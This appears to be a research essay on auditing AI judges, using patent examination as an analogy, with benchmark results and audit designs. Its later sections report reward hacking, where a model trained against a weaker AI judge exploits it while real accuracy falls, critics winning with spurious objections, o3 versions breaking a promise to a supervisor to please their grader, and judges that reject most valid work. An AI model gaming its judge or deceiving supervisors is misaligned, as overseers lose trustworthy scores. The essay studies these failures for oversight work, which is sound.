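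Of the ten models tested with and without reasoning first, nine recognised more allowable claims when they reasoned, though some barely changed. By contrast, human examiners grant fewer patents when they have more time, perhaps because they can search for more objections, which these models couldn't do.

Searching is also much harder in practice than choosing among eight documents. Patsnap, a company that sells patent search software, tested its product and several AI models on 340 searches for documents that search reports label "X", meaning that they defeat a claim by themselves. Even within the top 100 results, Patsnap's product found only 37 percent of these documents, and ChatGPT 5.6 found about 31 percent. A vendor's test that ranks its own product first is weak evidence about which tool is best, but Patsnap had no reason to understate its own score.

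A larger independent test of how well models search is now possible, because Higham, Kotula and colleagues (2026) have published about 850,000 citations from American office actions. The citations include only documents that examiners found, so a test based on them will count it as a mistake when a model finds a better document that the examiner missed.

### Writing the whole office action

*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing complete office actions, and then on writing applicants' replies to real ones. It used the full histories of 480 recent patents, which contain 1,075 office actions. The models had to decide whether to allow the application, reject it for the first time, reject it finally, or accept the invention but ask for formal corrections.

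The best model matched the examiner's decision 53 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent for always choosing allowance. Some errors came from confusing first and final rejections, a procedural mistake, but the models also often rejected applications that examiners had allowed.

Prior art made little difference to these decisions. GPT-5-mini matched the examiner 51.4 percent of the time with no prior art, 50.0 percent with the references from the actual examination, and 52.7 percent when it had to pick out the relevant documents from a mixture of real references and search results. A judge that relied on prior art should do clearly better with the right documents than with none.

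Wang and colleagues also compared the models' objections with the examiners'. They call an objection fabricated if the examiner didn't raise it.

| Legal test | Fabrication rate | Share of examiners' objections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible subject matter | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| Novelty | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| Non-obviousness | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| Clear disclosure | 60.0% | 19.9% |

The models raised too many obviousness rejections, the opposite of the mistake hurried examiners make. A language model can write a plausible rejection in seconds, whether or not the documents support it. The patent evidence that too little effort leads to acceptance depends on objections taking work to produce, which isn't true for a model that will invent them.

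Some of the "fabricated" objections may be correct, however, because the patent office's own reviews show that examiners sometimes fail to make a rejection they should have made. Every application in both benchmarks was eventually allowed, so neither benchmark contains the applications that most clearly deserved to fail. The true rate of false rejection is probably lower than the reported one, but nobody can tell by how much without checking the disputed objections against the documents.

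The models did far better as applicants than as examiners. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave GPT-5-mini's replies 8.7 out of 10 for soundness and its office actions between 2.5 and 3.4. It gave the same office actions about 8 for style. Three human experts also scored a sample, and the AI judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68, close to the 0.73 between the experts. Replying is easier because the office action already lists the points to answer. But if models argue for an application better than they examine it, a developer who uses the same model to write work and to judge it can expect polished arguments that the judge isn't good at testing.

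### What an application's text can predict

Spangher and colleagues ask how much of a human verdict anyone could predict from the text. Their patent task has about 579,000 texts and 1.3 million judgments by examiners. They compare three predictors. The first uses only features that a program can check, such as a text's length. The second adds the written criteria, and the third also trains on the full text.

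They measure each predictor by its AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen granted application above a randomly chosen refused one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable part that written criteria capture is then:

share = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC with full text − 0.5)

If the full-text model scores 0.70 and the written criteria score 0.67, the share is (0.67 − 0.50) ÷ (0.70 − 0.50), or 85 percent. The figure of at least 85 percent for law also covers public comments on proposed regulations and answers to legal questions, so the share for patents alone may differ.

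The share can be high even if the criteria don't explain most of the verdict. In this example, the best predictor would still rank the refused application higher 30 percent of the time. An examiner's personal leniency mostly falls into this unpredictable part, so verdicts can depend heavily on the examiner even when the share is 85 percent.

The remaining gap of 15 percent is also ambiguous, because it might come from a real quality that experts recognise but struggle to describe, or from a habit of examiners that has nothing to do with merit. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove misleading signals, for example by finding features that reflect how a text was collected and adjusting the predictions for them. That makes the second explanation less likely, but a test based on verdicts can't rule it out completely. In their data from a mathematics website, automated checks of correctness barely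 predicted which answers people accepted, so predicting acceptance can be very different from judging correctness.

### What a model learns from examiners' verdicts

Training a model on patent examiners' decisions can make it agree with examiners much more often. When Lim and colleagues trained three small models this way, the models' scores on the verdict step rose from between 15 and 29 to between 48 and 52, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 45. But the training could have taught the models to judge inventions, to imitate examiners, or both.

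An examiner's verdict depends on the invention's merit, the examiner's leniency, and the time available. If the office assigned applications completely at random, a model trained on these verdicts would learn roughly the average examiner's leniency, including the effect of limited time.

Applications aren't assigned to examiners completely at random, because examiners specialise. Suppose that 60 percent of applications deserve a patent in both battery casings and hose clamps, but the casings go to examiners who grant 80 percent and the clamps to examiners who grant 50 percent. A model trained on the verdicts will learn to favour casings, even without the examiners' names, because the technology indicates which group of examiners handled the application. Base hours also differ between technologies, so the model can learn the effect of time pressure in the same way.

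A model trained on examiners' decisions can also learn their reactions to style. *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (Zhao, Zhang and Peng, 2026) found that applications with the most promotional wording were about 5.5 percentage points less likely to succeed than similar ones with the least. The reaction varied with the examiner's experience and gender.

Tests that score models against the same examiner verdicts won't reveal these problems, and may give models that have them higher scores. Suppose examiners wrongly grant 10 of 100 applications, and these 10 are all in a field where the examiners don't know the right search terms. A judge that is always correct will match the examiners on 90 applications, while a model that has learned to approve that field but is otherwise correct will match them on all 100.

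This matters for superhuman outputs because developers often train AI judges on human ratings. If raters approve work whenever they run out of time before finding a fault, the judge will learn to rate work with well-hidden faults as good. This is an inference from the patent evidence, but it assumes only that the faults raters miss share a recognisable feature.

### Labels that don't depend on one examiner

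Adjusting the verdicts for the examiner would remove part of the problem. Suppose two examiners each receive 100 applications, of which 60 deserve a patent. The lenient examiner grants 54 good applications and 16 bad ones, and the strict examiner grants 36 good and 4 bad. The lenient examiner is then correct in 77 percent of grants and 80 percent of rejections, while the strict examiner is correct in 90 percent of grants and 60 percent of rejections. Ordinary training treats all these verdicts as equally reliable.

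A developer could instead fit a model of this form:

tendency to grant = merit, estimated from the text + examiner's leniency + effect of the hours allowed

To judge new applications, the developer would hold the last two terms fixed, so that only merit varies. As in a leniency design, the developer should estimate an examiner's leniency from their decisions on other applications. The method can't remove mistakes that all examiners make.

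Adjusting for examiner leniency requires the examiner's name and art unit. PANORAMA includes both, while PatRe omits examiners' names for privacy. But PANORAMA has fewer applications than the patent office has examiners, so the leniency figures would have to come from the office's wider records. PANORAMA also contains only applications that succeeded without a final rejection, so those handled by strict examiners will tend to be stronger than those handled by lenient ones, and the adjustment would have to account for that.

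PANORAMA could help find mistaken rejections in another way, because it has the claims from before and after the dispute. If an examiner rejected an independent claim and later allowed it word for word, the applicant probably won the argument. A dependent claim is less informative, since its meaning changes when the applicant amends the claim it refers to. Researchers could check the labels for these rejected independent claims first, though some examiners may have given in to a bad argument.

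A model trained on labels from later challenges could learn about mistakes that examiners routinely miss, but those labels cover only the tiny and unusual group of patents that somebody challenged. The model might also learn to recognise patents that are worth attacking.

*PILOT-Bench* (2025) uses about 18,000 decisions by the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to test whether models can identify the legal issues, the rules the board applied and the outcome. Commercial models named exactly the right set of issues more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent for the best open model. This shows that commercial models can usually recognise what a dispute is about, which is easier than deciding who is right.

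The cases in *PILOT-Bench* are appeals by applicants against rejections, so the board's decisions can correct false rejections but don't cover patents that examiners wrongly granted. An AI judge trained only on these corrections would see examiners overruled only for being too strict. Developers would give an AI judge the same one-sided training if they corrected it only when somebody complained about a rejection.

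### AI in the patent office

The US patent office has expanded its AI search tools to help cut its backlog, and now wants to give examiners AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reported in October that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, thinks agents could shorten the review process to one year. He gave phone conversations as the reason. As described, the agents would assist examiners, who would presumably still decide and sign.

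A faster process could make verdicts better or worse, depending on what the office does with the time saved. If an agent saves an examiner 5 of the 20 hours on an application and the examiner uses them to search, the promotion studies suggest that fewer bad applications will get through. If the office takes the 5 hours away, the result depends on whether the agent's work is as good as the examiner's would have been. The office could find out by first giving agents to randomly chosen examiners, then having reviewers repeat some of the searches from both groups without knowing which examiners had agents.

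Agents will also change what AI developers can learn from examiners' verdicts. PANORAMA's data end in 2024, before the office announced its agents. If examiners later start from an agent's search or draft, their decisions will contain some of the agent's mistakes, and a model trained on those decisions will learn them. An AI judge that agrees with such an examiner may only be agreeing with another AI model, so developers should keep a set of verdicts from examiners who worked without an agent.

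## Tests of AI judges with known errors and persuasive submissions

Some patent applicants tailor their applications to how examiners work, and a model in training can adapt to its AI judge in much the same way. A judge may catch most ordinary mistakes and still accept bad work shaped to get past it, so researchers need to test judges on both kinds of work. They can often test AI judges on work where they know the right answer, which is rarely possible with patents.

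### Rewritten claims and long reference lists

Examiners told GAO that when applicants rewrite their claims late in the process, the result can be what one examiner called "essentially a new application". They also complained that applicants submit long lists of prior art, with large numbers of earlier patents, knowing that examiners may not have time to read them all. Officials told GAO that applicants may instead submit these long lists because they are afraid of seeming to hide something.

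The patent office tested the effect of these lists in 2024 with a research unit of 36 senior examiners. In the first phase, the length of a list poorly predicted how long it took to review. Among applications with more than 100 references, about 29 percent of the lists took less than an hour and about 41 percent took three to four hours. In the second phase, one group of examiners read the list only after deciding whether an application was patentable. About 93 percent of them kept their first office action unchanged.

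GAO describes this result as preliminary, and it has two possible explanations. The lists may have contained little that mattered beyond what the examiners had already found. Or the examiners may have already made up their minds and read too quickly to notice a document that should have changed the decision. The office could find out which by adding to some of the lists a document that it knows defeats the claims, then counting how many examiners notice it.

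### Promotional language

Applicants can also try to influence an examiner by praising the invention. Zhao and colleagues counted how often 135 promotional words, such as "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented", appeared in 2.75 million American applications filed between 2010 and 2023. They divided the applications into five equal groups by the density of these words, then matched applications in the top group with applications in the other four that were similar in technical novelty, writing style, the experience of the inventors and attorneys, and other factors. Applications in the group with the fewest promotional words were granted 5.5 percentage points more often than matched applications in the top group. The average grant rate was 68.5 percent.

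The least experienced examiners reacted badly to promotional language, while the most experienced fifth reacted slightly favourably. Promotional language also didn't hurt applications in electricity and electronics.

Zhao and colleagues argue that examiners are penalising some of the best inventions, because applications with more promotional words combined technologies in more unusual ways and led to more heavily cited patents. But the link with novelty is weak. An extra percentage point of promotional words, which is a large increase, was associated with a rise of only 0.37 points in an application's novelty percentile. The citation figures cover only granted patents, and if examiners hold promotional applications to a higher standard, the ones they grant will look better than average. The study is observational, so differences the matching missed may explain part of the penalty.

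A researcher can settle this kind of question for an AI judge by adding promotional words to an output and submitting it again. If the verdict changes more often than between identical runs, the wording is the cause. Promotional words may not sway AI judges in the same direction as examiners, since many AI judges favour features unrelated to correctness, such as length.

### Errors planted in research papers

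A planted error is a known fault that a researcher puts into a judge's workload to measure how often the judge catches it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included misreported citations, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and general problems such as contradictions. Twelve AI reviewers then read the altered papers and the originals. The table lists some of these reviewers and the share of planted errors each one caught.

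| Reviewer | Citations (astrophysics) | Numbers (astrophysics) | Mathematics (astrophysics) | All errors (astrophysics) | All errors (machine learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 73% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 9% | 42% | 19% | 29% | 34% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 71% | 77% |
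| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and look up papers. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 programs to check the astrophysics papers. With a one-sentence request, it wrote none, although it had the same tools. It never retrieved a cited paper in either case, which helps explain why it missed so many citation errors. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, is required to retrieve cited papers and did much better on citations in astrophysics. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the other models' training seemed to cover the literature already.

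Examiners who are short of time also seem to make fewer of the rejections that take the most searching. A developer can't rely on an AI judge to do optional work, and may need to require the important checks.

For most reviewers, fewer than 10 percent of the objections to the original papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable, and in machine learning 67 percent of them were false. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 original astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8 percent were clearly false. A judge that rejected every paper with a valid objection might therefore have rejected all 15, so a developer who wants a verdict also has to decide which faults matter. The adjudication also relied on AI models, and a person checked the detection verdicts for only one paper.

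Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times found no extra errors. This is consistent with each model having fixed blind spots that differ from other models'.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be missing. Omissions may be a serious problem for AI judges generally, because a judge can't find a missing step by examining only the steps that are there.

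The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so he made harder ones. The figure of 71 therefore depends on how hard he made the errors as well as on the model. He also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and a reviewer that comments on everything will catch more planted errors.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar test across eight fields, in which the best system found 71.6 percent of the errors. The catch rates for two of the systems may instead understate what they could find, because they gave only their five to ten most important comments per paper.

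### Flawed proofs and faulty code

Researchers can also collect work that already contains mistakes. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on AI-written olympiad solutions that human experts had graded. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 77 to 88 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

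A strict step-by-step prompt nearly eliminated false acceptances for most models, but it also led the judges to reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points. A test using only flawed proofs would have made this prompt look very successful.

Naik and colleagues also examined why GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes it repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. In other cases it filled a gap with its own argument and credited the proof for it. One of their prompts makes use of this gap-filling by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. They combined several such prompts and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 runs approved it, which improved the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9 points.

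*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested harder proofs, of which 10 were flawed and 11 valid. The ordinary AI judges missed the flaws and objected to valid proofs over conventions that mathematicians usually leave unstated. A system that checked each step separately caught all 10 flawed proofs, though with so few proofs its true catch rate could be as low as about 70 percent. It passed 8 of the 11 valid proofs. It failed one of the other three because it read a definition literally, when experts would have assumed an extra condition.

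Judges of code often err towards rejection. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models frequently rejected correct programs, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. These checkers rejected 79 to 96 percent of the bad work but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of the valid work. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers rejected every attempt to cheat but accepted only 23 percent of the valid solutions.

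### Judges that approve nearly everything

Other judges have the opposite fault and accept too much bad work. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback that AI models had written about 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The judges recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on AI judges used in training, describes a milder case in mathematics, where a judge accepted 33.6 percent of bad answers and rejected 16.2 percent of good ones. The survey also mentions a mathematics model, AceMath-7B-RM, that erred in the other direction, accepting 2.0 percent of bad answers and rejecting 39.2 percent of good ones.

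| Judge | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judges of programming feedback (*Beyond Consensus*) | Over 96% | Over 75% |
| Mathematics judge (*Checking the Checkers*) | 84% | 34% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (*Checking the Checkers*) | 61% | 2% |
| Checkers written by 19 models (*VerifierBench*) | 21–70% | 4–21% |

The tasks differ, so we can't use the table to rank the judges. It shows that AI judges have no common tendency to accept or reject work. The two mathematics judges have similar skill, with gaps of about 50 and 59 percentage points between their acceptance rates for good and bad work, but one is much more lenient than the other.

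A lenient judge can have high overall accuracy when most of the work is good. In the next table, the judge always accepts 96 percent of good work and 75 percent of bad work, and only the share of good work changes.

| Share of work that is good | Share the judge accepts | Judge's accuracy | Share of accepted work that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 89% | 8% |
| 50% | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| 20% | 79% | 39% | 76% |

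In the first row, only 10 percent of the work is bad, so accepting most of the bad work barely lowers the judge's accuracy. The larger danger is that the acceptance rate falls only from 94 to 79 percent when good work falls from 90 to 20 percent of the total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains that an uncorrected acceptance rate overstates quality when the work is poor and can understate it when nearly all the work is good. A developer who moves a judge from routine tasks to harder ones may therefore see little sign that the work has become worse.

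### Training a model to please its judge

Training changes the work that a judge receives, because outputs that exploit even a small weakness in the judge earn rewards and become more common. In a simple model, 60 of every 100 outputs are good, and the judge accepts 90 percent of them. Another 38 are bad in ordinary ways, and the judge accepts 20 percent of those. The last 2 are bad in a way that the judge never catches. Each round of training makes each kind of output more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

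| Rounds of training | Outputs that are good | Outputs the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 64% |
| 5 | 95% | 91% |
| 30 | 56% | 94% |
| 50 | 13% | 99% |

At first, the judge eliminates the ordinary bad outputs. Then the bad outputs it misses become more common relative to the good ones, because it still rejects a tenth of the good ones. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so the shift can't be detected from that rate.

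Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this pattern at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress. The model's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked at about 73 percent and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the judge model stayed the same throughout.

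The reward was the average of eight verdicts by the same judge, but averaging didn't prevent the problem. A developer with the answers could have stopped training at the peak, but nobody would know where the peak was for superhuman outputs.

### Models that follow their grader

A model that does good work because its developer wants it may behave exactly like one that does so because its judge rewards it. The difference appears only when the judge rewards something other than what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training, rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

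The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

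Honesty isn't a neutral subject, so Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly, while their choices between users and developers changed much less. The trend was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the result may not apply to the released model. The invented documents themselves also affected behaviour, as both sets made the early version more honest than before.

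A patent examiner knows that the applicant wants a patent and can treat the applicant's arguments with suspicion, but a developer may not know whether a model is trying to do good work or to satisfy its judge. If the model is trying to satisfy its judge, a high score is weak evidence of how it will behave where the judge is absent or mistaken.

### Arguments for and against

During examination, only the examiner looks for reasons to refuse a patent, but AI developers can supply an opponent from the start. In a debate, one model defends an answer, another argues against it, and a judge that may be weaker than both decides who is right. This should help if checking an objection is easier than finding it.

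*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles. It compared judges that saw only a defence of an answer with judges that also saw the response of an independent critic, which could agree or disagree with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, where false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false rejections hardly changed.

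The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges in these pairings also checked less when they had a critic. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can easily test both conditions before relying on a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from further rounds of argument. On the programming problems, adding a second model to defend the answer made almost no difference.

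The newest results suggest that debate helps people more reliably than it helps weaker models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people who had no expertise in the scientific topics discussed. About half of them started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

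This is a real improvement, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. With no belief planted in advance, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is too much to dismiss. Some judges are evidently more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a good argument. In groups of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, outnumbered members with the right answer gave it up more often than outnumbered members with the wrong answer corrected theirs. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern.

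These experiments leave the debaters unchanged, whereas training gives them many chances to learn what persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained their model to play both the solver and a critic, whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. The peak was 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when an answer checker replaced the judge. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

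The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They describe a concurrent study by Wells and others in which the solver became more accurate but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections. Training with a critic used smaller adjustments at each step, so slower learning may explain part of the delay before the judge's performance declined.

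### Errors that nobody knows how to plant

The planted errors in these tests are all mistakes that researchers, or models they used, could make deliberately. Real mistakes may be of other kinds, or of the same kinds in different proportions. In the astrophysics papers, for example, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 80 percent of the wrong numbers and 18 percent of the wrong citations. If real errors were split evenly between the two, it would catch about 49 percent of them, but if four-fifths were wrong citations, it would catch only about 30 percent. Researchers can adjust for the mix if they know it, but they can't adjust for a kind of error that no judge ever catches.

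Natural errors avoid part of this problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a mistake, and checks whether a judge can locate it. Experts made these mistakes and initially missed them. But somebody eventually noticed them, so the mistakes that are hardest to detect are probably underrepresented, just as court records omit invalid patents that nobody challenged.

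Planted errors may differ even more from a model's own mistakes when the outputs are superhuman. A researcher can change one step of a correct proof and see whether the judge notices. But an advanced model's own mistake might be a plausible assumption that runs through the whole argument. No specialist would know to question it, and the judge may share it. A high catch rate on altered steps suggests that the judge catches careless errors, but it is little evidence that the judge would catch such an assumption.

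People can sometimes measure accuracy without knowing the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* relies on specialists who can rule out an answer in their own field, as when a cardiologist says that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease. In a simple version, each question has *K* possible answers and a specialist rules out one wrong answer chosen at random. Then:

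model's accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out answer

With four possible answers, a model that picks the ruled-out answer 10 percent of the time is wrong on about 30 percent of questions, because the specialist rules out any particular wrong answer only a third of the time. The same calculation would work for an AI judge that has to choose among listed answers, but not directly for one assessing a long proof or a research plan, where nobody can list the possible mistakes in advance.

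## Audit designs and the failures each one catches

An audit can catch one kind of failure and miss another. Rerunning an AI judge on last year's cases will show whether it has become more lenient, but won't reveal a fault that the judge has always missed. Developers therefore have to choose audits based on the failures that worry them most.

In the table, biased review means rechecking some verdicts more than others, as the patent office does when it mainly rechecks its reviewers' findings of error. Selective challenge means people choose which accepted work to test, so nobody learns much about the rest.

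| Audit | Failures it detects | Failures it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment across judges | Severity differences | Shared errors, too little effort by all the judges | Running a second judge |
| Rejudging a random sample with more effort | Too little effort | Shared errors, work made to please the judge | Several times the usual effort per sampled case |
| Fixed set of old cases | Drift | Shared errors, new kinds of work made to please the judge | A rerun after every change to the judge |
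| Planted errors | Too little effort, drift in the catch rate | Faults that nobody thought to plant | Making the faults and finding sound work to put them in |
| Blind second judgment | Severity differences, biased review | Shared errors | A second verdict per sampled case |
| Paid challengers | Work made to please the judge, some shared errors | Faults in work that nobody chooses to test | Prizes, and checking the challengers' claims |
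| Forced challenge of random accepted work | Selective challenge, work made to please the judge, some shared errors | False rejections, faults that challengers can't find | A thorough search even when the work is sound |
| Review of rejections | Biased review, excessive strictness | All false acceptances | A careful check of each sampled rejection |

### Random assignment across judges

To compare two judges' severity, a developer randomly assigns each output to one of them and compares their acceptance rates. This takes very little extra work if both judges are already running. With data on later failures, the developer can also do the marginal-case calculation.

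The comparison should cover only the period when both judges were available. Suppose judge A accepts 50 percent of outputs in spring and 70 percent in summer, because the model producing them has improved. Judge B starts in summer and also accepts 70 percent. If A judged equal numbers in both seasons, its overall rate is 60 percent, so B looks 10 points more lenient although the two judges are equally strict. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest comparing patent examiners only within the same art unit and period to avoid this problem.

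Random assignment can also show the effect of acceptance, such as whether accepting AI-written changes to a program leads to more crashes. But this works only if the judges affect the program solely by accepting or rejecting changes. If the lenient judge also gives better advice, and the model uses it to fix the code, the comparison mixes the effect of acceptance with the effect of the advice.

A revised output should go back to the judge that rejected it. Otherwise a model can keep resubmitting its work until it reaches a lenient one.

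### Rejudging a random sample with more effort

This audit tests whether a judge accepts bad work because it stops looking too soon:

1. Draw a random sample of accepted outputs, say 300.
2. Rerun the judge on each of them, once with its usual reasoning budget and once with ten times as much.
3. Whenever the judge now rejects an output, have a person check the fault it names.
4. Compare the number of real faults that each rerun found.

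The rerun with the usual budget matters because an AI judge's verdicts vary by chance. If that rerun finds real faults in 6 outputs and the longer one finds them in 21, the extra effort accounts for about 15 faulty outputs, or 5 percent of the sample. The audit uses about as much compute as 3,300 ordinary verdicts.

Running the judge at several budgets shows whether more effort would help. If doubling the budget reveals 12 faults, quadrupling it reveals 18 and multiplying it by eight reveals 20, the judge has found nearly all the faults it can find by working harder. There may be many others that it can't find at any budget.

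For some superhuman outputs, nobody can confirm the whole answer, but specialists can rule out particular answers, which gives partial labels. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to combine these with a small number of full labels. Partial labels carry less information than full ones. If questions have four possible answers and a model gets 70 percent of them right, it takes nearly four partial labels to estimate its accuracy as precisely as one full label would. Partial labels could still be worth using if full labels are very expensive.

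### A fixed set of old cases

To measure leniency drift, a developer can keep a fixed set of cases and rerun the judge on it whenever the model, the instructions or the budget changes. Suppose the set has 500 outputs. After an update, the judge accepts 30 that it used to reject and rejects 10 that it used to accept. That is a net increase of 20 acceptances, or 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the developer had compared the old judge on one set of 500 outputs with the new judge on a different set of 500, the margin would have been about 6 points, too wide to detect the change.

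Before attributing changed verdicts to the update, the developer should run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. If the right answers are known, the developer can also check whether the changes made the judge more accurate. For example, if 25 of the 30 new acceptances are good work and 8 of the 10 new rejections are bad work, the update corrected 33 mistakes and introduced 7.

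A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful over time. Models may train on the cases, and developers may adjust the judge until it does well on them. The set also can't include tricks that models learn later. Developers can reduce these problems by keeping the cases secret, adding a new batch every few months, and reporting results for the old cases separately.

### Planted errors and a corrected error rate

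A planted-error audit starts with outputs that people have good reason to think are correct. The developer puts known faults into some of them, leaves others unchanged and mixes both into the ordinary workload, so the judge can't tell it is being tested. The developer then records how often the judge flags the faulty outputs and the unchanged ones.

These two rates can correct an audit of real work. Suppose an auditor, who may be a person or another AI model, checks 400 outputs that a judge accepted and flags 12 of them, or 3 percent. In a planted-error test, the same auditor caught 60 percent of the bad work and flagged 1 percent of the good work. The 12 flags therefore probably include some false alarms, and the auditor has probably missed some bad outputs. The correction works like the one for a judge's acceptance rate:

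share bad = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or 3.4 percent.

This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the auditor catches only 20 percent of real errors, the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.20 − 0.01), or 10.5 percent. About 8 of the 12 flags are correct under either assumption, but the auditor has missed about 5 bad outputs under the first and about 34 under the second. Checking the 12 flags by hand therefore can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Catch rates in published tests vary so much between kinds of error that both assumptions are realistic.

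The sample adds more uncertainty. With 12 flags in 400 outputs, the corrected rate could plausibly be 1 to 7 percent on the first assumption and 3 to 22 percent on the second. The false alarm rate also matters a great deal when errors are rare. If it is 3 percent, all 12 flags could be false alarms. That problem would be solved if people checked the flags, because the developer could then divide the number of confirmed errors by the catch rate. If people confirmed 8 of the 12, the estimate would be 8 ÷ 0.60, or about 13 bad outputs in 400.

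### Blind second judgment

A blind second judgment works like parallel examination of patents. A second auditor examines a random sample of accepted and rejected work without seeing the first auditor's verdicts. Someone then compares their findings and checks the faults that only one auditor reported.

The overlap between the two lists can also be used to estimate how many errors neither auditor found. Suppose that, in the same set of outputs, one auditor finds 30 real errors and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second auditor found 12 of the first auditor's 30 errors, or 40 percent. If the second auditor finds 40 percent of all errors, the 20 errors on that auditor's list imply 50 in total:

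estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

Together, the auditors have found 38 different errors, so about 12 remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

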